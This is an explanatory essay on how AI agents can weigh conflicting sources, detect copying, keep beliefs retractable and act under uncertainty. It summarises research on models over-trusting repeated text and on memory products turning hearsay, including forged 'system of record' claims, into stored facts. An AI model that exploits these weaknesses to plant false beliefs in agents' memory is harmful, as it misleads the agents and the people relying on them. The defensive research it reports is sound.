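| Which terminal takes refrigerated containers? | North | North | South | North |
| What is the speed limit on the quay? | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |
| How many days of storage are free? | 5 | 7 | 3 | None (three-way tie) |

On the three questions without a tie, Site A matches the accepted answer every time, Site B twice and Site C once, so their new weights are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. In round two, these weights settle the last question, which a simple vote left tied, in favour of Site A's five days. Site A now scores 4/4, Site B 2/4 and Site C 1/4. Round three accepts the same answers, so the loop ends. It has found the right answer to all four questions and the true accuracy of every site without any outside information.

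Weighting sources directly by their reliability is crude. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Five independent sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time multiply the odds by 1.5 each, or about 7.6 together, so the 90 per cent source should outweigh all five.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version of the loop in 1979, for doctors who assessed the same patients differently. In step 2, their method keeps a probability for every possible answer instead of picking one. In step 3, it estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, such as how often a doctor calls a healthy patient unfit. For the port, this would mean estimating a driver's rate of false alarms separately from his rate of missed closures. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

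Dawid and Skene's method assumes conditional independence. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that even when this assumption holds, such methods recover error rates only "up to relabelling". For yes-or-no questions, the data would fit equally well if every inferred answer were reversed and the reliable sources were treated as unreliable ones. The agent therefore has to assume that most sources do better than chance. It also has to assume that the truth explains their agreement, an assumption their answers alone can't test. If most of the websites share an outdated timetable, the loop may measure how closely each site follows that timetable.

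Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu adapted the idea to the web in 2007 with an algorithm called TruthFinder. It sets a website's trustworthiness to the average confidence of its claims, then calculates a claim's confidence from the trustworthiness of the websites that make it. In the basic formula, two sites with a trustworthiness of 60 per cent give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent. This is the probability that at least one of two independent sites is right. But the sites agree, so on a yes-or-no question they are either both right or both wrong, and Bayes' rule with an even prior gives only 69 per cent. Websites also copy each other, and Yin, Han and Yu knew that this made the formula's results too high. They added a factor that reduced the confidence of all claims, but did not try to work out which sites were copying.

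### What a copy does to the loop

Suppose Site B stops doing its own research and copies Site C, the least accurate of the three. Both now report that the gate closes at 18:00, that the South terminal takes refrigerated containers and that storage is free for three days. All three claims are wrong, but each beats Site A's correct answer by two votes to one. The majority is right only about the speed limit, which all three sites report correctly.

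| Site | True accuracy after B copies C | Estimate before copying | Estimate after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The loop now rates the two bad sites as perfect and the good one, Site A, as nearly useless, and the second round makes the mistake worse. Site A would have lost a simple vote by 2 to 1. With the re-estimated weights, it loses by 2 to 0.25, so several honest newcomers might not be enough to overturn the result.

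In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed using shared errors to detect copying. Two good websites will often agree because they are both right, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sites will both give the right answer 64 per cent of the time, and the same wrong answer 0.4 per cent of the time. If one copies the other, these figures are 80 and 20 per cent. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared mistake multiplies them by 50. A program that detects likely copying can then give the copier less weight.

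This remedy works only if the agent has some idea of which answers are wrong. In the example, the loop has already accepted the false answers that Sites B and C share, so their agreement gives little sign of copying. The agent needs at least a few answers from elsewhere. If the company's own records show lorries leaving by the main gate at 19:30, both sites are wrong about the closing time, and the agent has good reason to suspect that one copied the other.

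### How much copying there is

Most copying in the news comes from ordinary business arrangements, such as agency stories and shared ownership. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. This is probably an underestimate, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the collection and many near-copies were outside it. In a labelled sample of 150 pairs that the detector had matched, 52 came from the same news agency story and 40 from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

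The software found copies by comparing sequences of words. It linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues then measured how many of the names, numbers and dates in the later article were new. This caught 91 per cent of the rewrites by one model and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 per cent of articles by journalists who had worked from the same press release or agency story, since journalists usually add details of their own.

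They also simulated a model that kept learning from a stream of news. Accepting a claim after three reports admitted every lie with ten copies but only a quarter of the true claims, most of which had fewer than three reports. Requiring two separate chains of copies was better but still admitted 57 per cent of those lies. The detector had an 8 per cent chance of missing each copy, and a single missed copy looked like a second source, so a liar could get a lie accepted by publishing more copies. The two-chain rule also did nothing against *collusion*, in which two outlets agree on a lie and write it up separately. The three-report rule rejected all of these lies, but only because each was reported by just two outlets.

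### How models choose between kinds of source

Language models have consistent preferences between sources, but repetition can override them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much this shifted the models' choices. Overall, the models preferred government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual.

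This order is a reasonable default for facts like dates of birth. But institutions can be wrong, and a driver at the gate may know about a closure before the government does. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

They then set two social media users against one government agency in three ways:

- When two different users each posted the same table, every model switched to the users' answer. The preference moved by 34 points on average compared with the version without repetition.
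- When one user's table simply appeared twice, every model again favoured it, and the average movement was 30 points.
- When a single table named both users as its source, the models kept their preference for the government, and the average movement was only 6 points.

The models responded to repeated text, and the number of people it came from had almost no effect. They should do nearly the opposite, because a second user may add evidence, but the same user repeating a claim does not.

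Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. They trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preference. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, but the improvement carried over to government agencies and social media users. We don't yet know whether it would also carry over to larger models or to ordinary prose, because every question used tables and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

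Learn2Discern found that models took almost no account of a site's measured reliability, but it tested a different ability from the study that found these preferences. A model can tell from a name such as "Civil Registry" or a social media handle what kind of source it is dealing with. The sites in Learn2Discern were all news sites, so a preference for newspapers over individuals couldn't help the models choose between them. For that, they needed to know each outlet's record, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that this knowledge was limited and inconsistently applied.

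The tasks also differed in how much the source could influence the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues asked about invented people, on whom the models had no information, while Learn2Discern asked about real quantities for which the models already had an answer. An agent may therefore sensibly prefer a port authority to a stranger but still be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

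### Impossible statistics among several sources

A source can also gain weight by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sound method. In some versions it added plausible statistics, and in others it added statistics that its method could not have produced. For example, it reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent from a sample of 2,400 customers, when the interval should have been more than fifty times as wide.

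When they reviewed the claim alone, all six models identified this specific flaw in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The other two flaws were harder to spot. Five models usually caught an implausibly high correlation in a public health example. At least 77 per cent of the time, the models missed an impossible *p*-value in a marketing example, which takes some specialist knowledge to recognise. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so their criticisms alone would not have separated good statistics from bad.

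When a model had four sources, its estimate moved further towards a source if that source gave valid statistics. When that source disagreed with all the others, impossible statistics had about 74 per cent as much additional effect as valid ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given one analyst's estimate that customer retention was 49 per cent, while the other sources put it at about 82 per cent. In its reasoning, the model labelled the analyst's interval "suspicious", but it still gave his analysis significant weight and estimated 52 to 55 per cent.

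The figure of 74 per cent combines three different situations. In the marketing example, models could seldom identify the flaw even in isolation, so much of the failure there was due to ignorance. In the customer example, the strongest models did better than the average suggests. Another measure was each source's share of the four sources' total influence on the answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the analyst's share was 60 per cent with no statistics, 72 per cent with valid ones and 60 per cent with impossible ones, so the impossible interval neither raised nor lowered his influence compared with giving no statistics.

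Warnings also reduced models' reliance on valid statistics. A general instruction to think critically did almost nothing, so Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact flaws. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, the checklist lowered Sonnet 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.64 to 0.19 and on valid ones from 0.72 to 0.42. They conclude that no warning made the models properly selective. This seems slightly overstated for GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. But a designer can't write such a checklist without knowing the flaws in advance, and the checklist increased reliance on impossible statistics in two of the smaller models.

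An agent can avoid part of the problem by checking each source's numbers before it reads the others. Ordinary code can run some of these checks, such as whether a confidence interval fits the stated sample size, without becoming more likely to reject valid statistics. A related defence, answering from each document separately, is among the later checks.

### Whether models notice shared sources

Several experiments from 2026 test whether models treat copies as extra evidence. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had no evidence except the reports. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

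| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Accepting a claim here can be reasonable, since the models had no way to tell the false claims from the true ones. But they shouldn't accept three copies more readily than one report, as the two small models did. The note about a shared source barely changed those models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different mistake. With the note, it should have accepted about 64 per cent of the claims, because three copies of a report are only as much evidence as one. Instead it accepted none, and it rejected true claims as firmly as false ones.

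The researchers also tried removing copies before giving the reports to a model. In their simulated news stream, giving a model only one report from each chain lowered the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims it accepted by at most about 4 points. This doesn't require the model to reason about copying, but it only helps when the software can detect the copies.

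A model can correctly identify that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, because a single clinical trial often produces several. One example used three papers about a migraine drug: the original paper from a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of the same trial, and a paper from a separate trial. When asked directly which paper was independent of the original, GPT-5.5 chose correctly ten times out of ten. But when asked to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent support five times out of five.

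The same thing happened with the two other drugs in the original test. On two more sets of papers, telling GPT-5.5 to group evidence by trial cut the error rate from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Repeating a question shows that an answer is stable, but the evidence about GPT-5.5 comes from only five sets of papers.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the same gap between recognising something and using it in a study of 13 models. They presented two sources that disagreed, one with seven correct reports out of eight and the other with four out of eight, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on which source it supported. GPT-6 Sol identified the better record every time and completely reversed its choices after the swap.

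Some models also responded strongly to independence when the scenario said where each report came from. In one test, two speakers either passed on the same original record or each had a separate one. Giving them separate records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In another test, where independence varied along with track records and the quality of the evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. So a designer can't assume that a model that handles shared sources well in one task will do so in another.

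The best current models can combine reports correctly when they have all the figures. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other, both models weighed them almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. Both followed the instruction perfectly, and where the reports were in fact independent, their answers missed the correct probability by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error).

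The same instruction affected smaller models differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna often failed to follow the instruction, but its answers improved slightly even with independent reports. The instruction is therefore worth testing on the model that will receive it. The prompt described the dependence in full, so these results don't show that any of the models would detect it without being told.

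An agent's own beliefs can share a source with the reports it reads. A model trained on an old port guide may already believe that the gate closes at 18:00, and a website based on the same guide will seem to confirm it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopted a source's errors more often when these matched wrong answers that the model already considered plausible. Two agents built on the same model may likewise agree because their beliefs come from the same source.

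### Counting where the evidence began

An agent can decide which reports to count separately by tracing each claim back to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that uses this method. Two websites that republish one press release have the same root, while two reporters who interviewed different witnesses have separate ones. An article saying that "multiple outlets report" a closure has no root of its own, so the agent should count it under whatever those outlets relied on.

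For the port, the agent can first group its reports by root. A notice from the port authority, a newspaper article quoting the notice and a forum post linking to the article all share one root. A driver's photograph of a locked gate is another root. The agent can then multiply the roots' likelihood ratios if it has no other reason to expect them to be wrong together. Several reports with one root may still be stronger evidence than a single report. For instance, if the newspaper called the port authority to confirm the notice, the article is some evidence that the notice isn't a forgery.

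When the reports come from other AI agents, a system can test for copying directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that tests whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing its neighbours' messages. If so, the system treats that agent's vote as partly derived from theirs and gives it less weight. An agent can't run this test on a human source such as a lorry driver. It can only look for signs of copying, such as the same spelling mistake or a second post that appeared in the same thread a few minutes after the first. If it finds no evidence either way, it should estimate the chance of copying and accept a credence between 30 and 77 per cent.

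## Storing claims so that they can be withdrawn

Suppose the agent decides that the two forum posts are independent and saves the note "port closed Wednesday, 77 per cent". An hour later the first driver deletes his post and writes that he meant a different port. The agent should go back to 30 per cent, the credence that the second post supports by itself. It can't work this out from the note, which mentions neither post.

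Fallibilism is of practical use to an agent only if the agent can tell which of its beliefs rested on grounds that have failed. If the agent had stored each post with its likelihood ratio, it could undo the first one by dividing the odds of 64/19 by 8, which gives 8/19, or a probability of 30 per cent. If it also learned that the second driver had copied the first, it would drop both posts and return to 5 per cent.

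Withdrawing a report is different from accepting its opposite. Since the driver got the port's name wrong, the agent should return to what it believed about a closure before he posted. If he had instead written "the port will be open", that would have been a new report, and evidence against a closure.

### Truth maintenance systems

In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed *truth maintenance systems*, programs that store each belief together with the reasons for it. According to Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), the stored reasons let a program update its beliefs efficiently when it retracts a hypothesis, and trace any belief back to the assumptions that support it. Despite the name, these programs only track whether a belief still has support, not whether it is true.

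A justification lists the other beliefs that a belief rests on. The system labels a belief "in" if everything listed in at least one of its justifications is also in, and "out" otherwise. Suppose the agent has taken the first driver's post alone as enough reason to plan for a closure. The table shows the agent's notes before and after the driver retracts the post.

| Note | Rests on | Before | After |
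|---|---|---|---|
| A. A user posted on Tuesday that the port would close | The forum page as the agent saw it | In | In |
| B. The user stands by his post | No retraction found | In | Out |
| C. The port will be closed on Wednesday | A, B and the assumption that such posts are good enough to plan on | In | Out |
| D. The detour costs less than a missed ship | The company's price list | In | In |
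| E. Reroute the shipment | C and D | In | Out |

The retraction removes B, so C and E lose their support. A stays in because the driver did post the message, and D stays in because it never depended on him. The agent no longer has a reason to think the port will be closed, but it hasn't concluded that the port will be open. If it had recorded a port authority notice as a separate justification for C, C and E would have stayed in.

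The support must not be circular. Suppose the agent later reads in its own log that it rerouted the shipment, and takes this as a sign that the port is closed. C would then support E and E would support C, so the agent could keep both notes even after the driver's retraction. A truth maintenance system prevents this by requiring a chain of justifications that starts from the basic assumptions and doesn't loop.

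Marking E as out doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. If the agent has changed the lorry's route, it has to notice that E is out and decide what to do about the lorry.

In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an *assumption-based* version. *MemShift* (2026) summarises it as labelling each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. With both the post and the notice on file, the agent would label "port closed" with two sets. One would contain "the driver stands by his post" and "such posts are good enough to plan on", and the other would contain "the notice is genuine". The agent could then see what it would believe if the notice were forged, without deleting anything. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents, notes that this lets several contexts coexist.

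### AGM belief revision

Philosophers and logicians approached the same problem by asking how beliefs should change rationally. The leading theory, *AGM*, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs. *Expansion* adds a sentence. *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it.

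Suppose the agent believes that the dockers will strike on Wednesday and that a strike always closes the port. It then learns that the port will be open. It has to give up either the belief about Wednesday's strike or the general rule, and logic alone doesn't determine which. One version of AGM ranks beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how useful each is in reasoning, and gives up the least entrenched. A general rule usually explains more than a belief about a single event, so the agent would usually keep the rule. This may be a mistake if the union announced the strike and the rule came from a forum. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) reports the criticism that AGM has no internal way to mark where a belief came from, or whether the agent derived it from other beliefs.

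The most disputed assumption about revision is *Success*, which requires the agent to believe the new sentence after revising. An agent that applied this to the content of forum posts would believe each post it read, and change its mind whenever the next one disagreed. Later theorists developed *non-prioritised* models, which can reject an input. As with Bayes' rule, a designer can also avoid most of the difficulty by using the report of the closure as the input, rather than the closure itself.

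AGM also assumes *Recovery*: if an agent removes a belief and then adds it back, it regains every belief it lost. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. They then learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. A system that recorded reasons would restore only the belief that she had a child, with the new source as its justification.

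### Recorded reasons in an agent's memory

Agents need this machinery because news of a failure often doesn't mention the beliefs it affects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that publish software. In one example, a library passes a security check because it uses a model that passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory correctly records that the library passed, and nothing in the request connects the library to the key.

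Their system, Tether, records which items each check relied on as the check is made, while that information is still available. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links and marks any affected result as unsettled, to prompt the agent to check it again. In simulated histories, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with a memory of separate facts published 62 per cent of the items that were failing because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3 per cent of them and ran 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but needed 32 per cent more checks than Tether.

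The code has to withdraw the claims. When the researchers instead showed the agent the records behind each result and let it reason about them, the agent published 2.6 per cent of the affected items.

Tether depends on capturing the links. In most of the tests, the user stated them in the same message that asked for the check. When the user stated them in another session, the failure rate rose to between 9 and 22 per cent. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the rate was 30 per cent even when the user stated the links with the request, because the model often failed to record a link or a failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should still verify everything if its links are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

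An agent also has to recognise which new information undermines an old note, since information on the same topic may not. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, whereas a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old one. Similarly, a driver's post about long queues at the port gives the agent no reason to drop its note about Wednesday's closure.

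### How memory turns remarks into facts

Many memory products do nearly the opposite of truth maintenance. They use a language model to rewrite conversations as short, standalone facts, and the reasons for those facts are among the first details lost. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, with remarks about a fictional employee, Alice, whose real access level was "viewer". One remark was buried in small talk about a broken coffee machine: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five test remarks into confident records, with no sign that a user had merely mentioned the claims.

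Kwon describes these remarks as hedged, but the five that the paper lists are just casual, and one begins "Just confirming". They are better evidence that the products drop who said something than that they drop words like "probably". Zep, a third product, did drop some hedges. It stored "rumor has it" claims as facts for 11 of 12 invented people, though it never did so with "probably".

Kwon tested which part of a record an agent responds to by giving five models the same false claim in different wordings and having them decide on requests for access. The table shows how often they wrongly granted access.

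| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
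| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81 per cent figure recurs because the agents granted whatever an admin would be allowed, so it reflects the mix of requests. Naming a source made almost no difference, even when the source was a forged official system, but hedges other than "reportedly" made a large difference. In a second task, approving expenses against an inflated budget, naming a source again had almost no effect, though "probably" restrained the models less than before. These results need not conflict with the finding of Schuster and colleagues that models prefer government agencies to social media users, because Schuster's models had to choose between two sources, while Kwon's had only one claim to go on.

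Models can mention that evidence is weak and still act on it. When the record read "reportedly", Sonnet granted access in 19 decisions and mentioned the record's doubtful status in 18 of them. GPT-4o-mini and Llama rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4, the strongest model in a further test, wrongly granted only 5 per cent of requests based on hearsay wording.

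A stored record can also be false without an attacker. In some test sessions, Alice really had been promoted, but later lost the role in a conversation that the memory never received. An agent using the stored record wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the same session included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none.

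### Warnings and second sources

A designer might try to repair such records by attaching a warning. Kwon compared a label saying that the access level was unverified with an instruction not to trust it and to *escalate*, or pass the decision to someone else, if the access level mattered to the decision. When the record was false, the label reduced wrong grants from 77 to 18 per cent for Sonnet but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. But when the record was correct, the label led Haiku to escalate 74 per cent of requests that it should have decided.

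The instruction stopped the wrong grants, but every model also escalated every request when the record was correct. This is a predictable result of the design, since the record was the only evidence of Alice's access level and the instruction told the models to escalate if they needed it. They had no way to tell a good record from a bad one. (How often an agent can afford to escalate is a question about acting.)

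Kwon then gave three of the models a second source, an authoritative staff directory. Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama made the right decision every time, whether the directory contradicted the record or agreed with it. But the directory was always correct by design, and Kwon had instructed the agents to check the record against it. The test doesn't show whether they would look for a second source unprompted, or what they would do if the directory were out of date.

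All these figures come from a single author's constructed scenarios, so they show how agents can fail rather than how often they fail in use. A simple remedy is to tell the model that writes the memory to keep hedges and attributions. In Kwon's test, this lowered wrong grants based on hearsay from 45 to 10 per cent and left confident statements usable. The instruction doesn't stop an attacker, who can write a confident lie.

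### Keeping a hedge through compression

Even a carefully worded note may lose its hedge when the agent later shortens its memory. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the note's format affects this. Each of 60 claims appeared in two versions with the same content. One gave the claim's *standing*, meaning its source and how certain it was, in brackets after the claim. The other used labelled fields such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then compressed each version together with seven unrelated notes into at most 25 words, or 12 in a harder condition. In a separate call, the same model saw only the compressed text and judged whether it still presented the claim as qualified.

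The labelled fields survived more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the standing of 30 per cent of claims with fields and 14 per cent with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved 56 and 41 per cent respectively. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 percentage points, almost the same as in Haiku's first test.

With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 per cent of the bracketed claims as bare facts but only 11 per cent of the labelled ones. This difference matters most for an agent, because a claim stored as a bare fact can mislead it, unlike one that disappears from memory.

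Kwon also varied the parts of the format. Adding labels helped both models, by about 10 and 13 points. Making the note longer without adding information didn't help either model. Writing the standing as full sentences instead of a clause added 12.5 points for Haiku and almost nothing for Sonnet, so a designer should test a format on the model that will do the compressing.

The fields did worst when sources disagreed. One claim was that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship. The sales team said it did, but the account plan listed Berlin. A single "SOURCE" field had to hold both, so the disagreement was reduced to one clause. The obvious fix is to allow several source fields, each with its own claim, but Kwon hasn't tested it.

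Both models come from the same company, and the effect was small when the memory had more room. An earlier version of the test, with only ten claims, showed no clear effect, and Kwon wrongly concluded from it that the result depended on the model family. The paper lists that conclusion among nine claims that Kwon made in drafts and later withdrew.

Labels still failed to preserve the standing of most claims in Haiku's tests, so a better solution is for the agent to keep the speaker, the original wording and the list of supporting notes in a database, outside the text that a model compresses. The agent already recorded most of these items when it first read the post. A program can also check them for errors, such as a certainty field that reads "asserted" when the original post contains "probably".

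### Why a tool adds no justification

Software can also make an agent's records look more reliable than they are. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that calls a tool named "risk_expert", which asks another language model to assess a task. The model answers "high risk". The agent's software then files this answer as a tool result, just as it would a reading from a database, and the agent treats it as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering* because a weakly supported claim ends up looking well supported without any new evidence.

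They divide tools into three classes. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A *computation*, such as sorting or filtering, derives its result from existing observations. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new claims. They argue that an agent may treat the output of observers and computations as observations, but never the output of generators.

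Romanchuk and Bondar's main result, which they call a theorem, assumes that the agent's claims and the tools' outputs are of the same type, that the software accepts every tool output as an observation, and that model-written claims can affect how firmly the agent asserts something. An agent could then make a claim, ask a model-based tool about it and use the answer to justify the claim. They conclude that circular justification is unavoidable in such a system, and that better models can't remove it. They ran no experiments, because they think the result follows from the assumptions.

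The conclusion is too strong if it means that a model's output can never be good evidence. Suppose a model has correctly predicted closures for two years from shipping data that the agent has never seen. Its prediction has a high likelihood ratio, just as a human expert's would, even though the model is a generator. Observers also make mistakes, like the vehicle tracker that returns a nine-hour-old position. And a database query may return a record that a language model wrote last week, so the agent can't tell where content came from by the class of the tool alone.

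A narrower version of their point is correct. Sending a claim through a tool doesn't by itself make it more likely to be true. Suppose the agent calls a port-status tool, and the language model inside it finds the driver's post and returns "closed". The agent now has two notes, the post and the tool result, but only one piece of evidence. It should record the post as the justification for the tool result, so that it withdraws both when the driver retracts the post.

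### Limiting assertion by provenance

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from. For *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a program that uses provenance to limit how firmly a language model may state a claim. The program measures the model's confidence both by the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer and by how often the model repeats the answer when asked again. It uses the lower of the two measures, then looks up the permitted wording in a fixed table.

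| Where the claim came from | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| The program's own inference | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| The user, in this session | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

The program also keeps a log of revisions. It doesn't always accept a correction, so it departs from AGM's Success assumption. If its confidence in a stored belief is below 0.75, it accepts the user's correction. Otherwise, it accepts the correction only if a document in its store agrees.

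Cochinescu tested the program with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in 120 simulated conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries. The program met three of the seven targets set in advance. Its design guaranteed one of those three, that every admission of error should match an entry in the revision log.

Another was that the program should accept true corrections more often than false ones. It accepted 87.5 per cent of the true ones and 42 per cent of the false ones, but these figures include corrections about countries for which it had no stored belief, all of which it accepted without checking. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, it accepted 12 of 27 true ones and 19 of 131 false ones. The size of this gap depends on how many of the right answers are in the document store.

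The provenance rules added little. Without the program, the model stated falsehoods as fact in 8.7 per cent of cases. A version of the program that used confidence but ignored provenance reduced this to about 3 per cent. The full version reduced it to 1.8 per cent, less than the improvement Cochinescu had targeted, and also answered fewer questions.

The rules made the program too cautious about good claims. Its lightly hedged answers were right 96.8 per cent of the time, and most of them were inferences from a capital to its continent, which are rarely wrong. Inferences about port closures would be wrong more often, so we can't tell from this test how useful the limits would be for less predictable questions.

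The table also treats all retrieved documents alike. This was reasonable for Cochinescu's small document store, but on the open web that category includes both a port authority's notice and a stranger's post. If the agent used its credence of 77 per cent as the confidence figure, the table would let it tell a customer without qualification that the port will be closed. The customer's own agent might then store that statement as a fact, with the haulage company as its source.

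## Acting on information that may be wrong

One driver's post has left the agent with a credence of about 30 per cent that the port will close. Suppose rerouting the shipment costs €2,000 whether or not the port closes, and sending it to a closed port costs €20,000. To find the *expected cost* of an option, the agent multiplies each possible cost by its probability and adds the results. Keeping the booking has an expected cost of 0.296 × €20,000, or about €5,900. Rerouting costs €2,000, so the agent should reroute, even though the port will probably be open.

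### The action threshold

A precaution that costs D and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than D/L, which here is 2,000/20,000, or 10 per cent. Before the agent read the post, its credence in a closure was 5 per cent, so keeping the booking was the better choice, with an expected cost of €1,000 against €2,000 for the precaution. The post was weak evidence, but it raised the credence above 10 per cent, which changed the decision even though a closure was still not likely.

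The threshold depends on the costs. If a missed ship cost only €5,000, the threshold would be 40 per cent and the same post would not justify rerouting. If a designer tells an agent to act on any claim that is more than 80 per cent likely to be true, that threshold will be wrong for most decisions. The calculation is right only if average costs are all the company cares about. If losing €20,000 would bankrupt it, the threshold should be lower.

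### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent can pay €100 to have someone phone the port authority, and the answer is always right. The company then pays for the detour only if the port is going to close, so the expected cost is 100 + 0.296 × 2,000, or about €693. This is €1,307 less than rerouting straight away.

An agent that has stored "the port will be closed" as a certainty instead calculates that rerouting costs €2,000 and phoning first costs €2,100, so it skips the call and loses the saving. Rerouting is still the better of the two original options, so someone who checked only whether the agent rerouted would not notice the mistake.

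Before its price is subtracted, the call is worth €1,407, which is the cost of the detour multiplied by the 70 per cent chance that the detour is unnecessary. The call is worth most, €1,800, when the agent's credence is exactly at the 10 per cent threshold. It is worth less than €100 only when the credence is under about 0.6 per cent or over 95 per cent.

The same reasoning works for any decision. Let *a* be an action, *s* a possible state of the world, *e* a possible result of the check, and U(*a*, *s*) how good the outcome is:

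Deciding now: max over *a* of Σₛ P(*s*) U(*a*, *s*)

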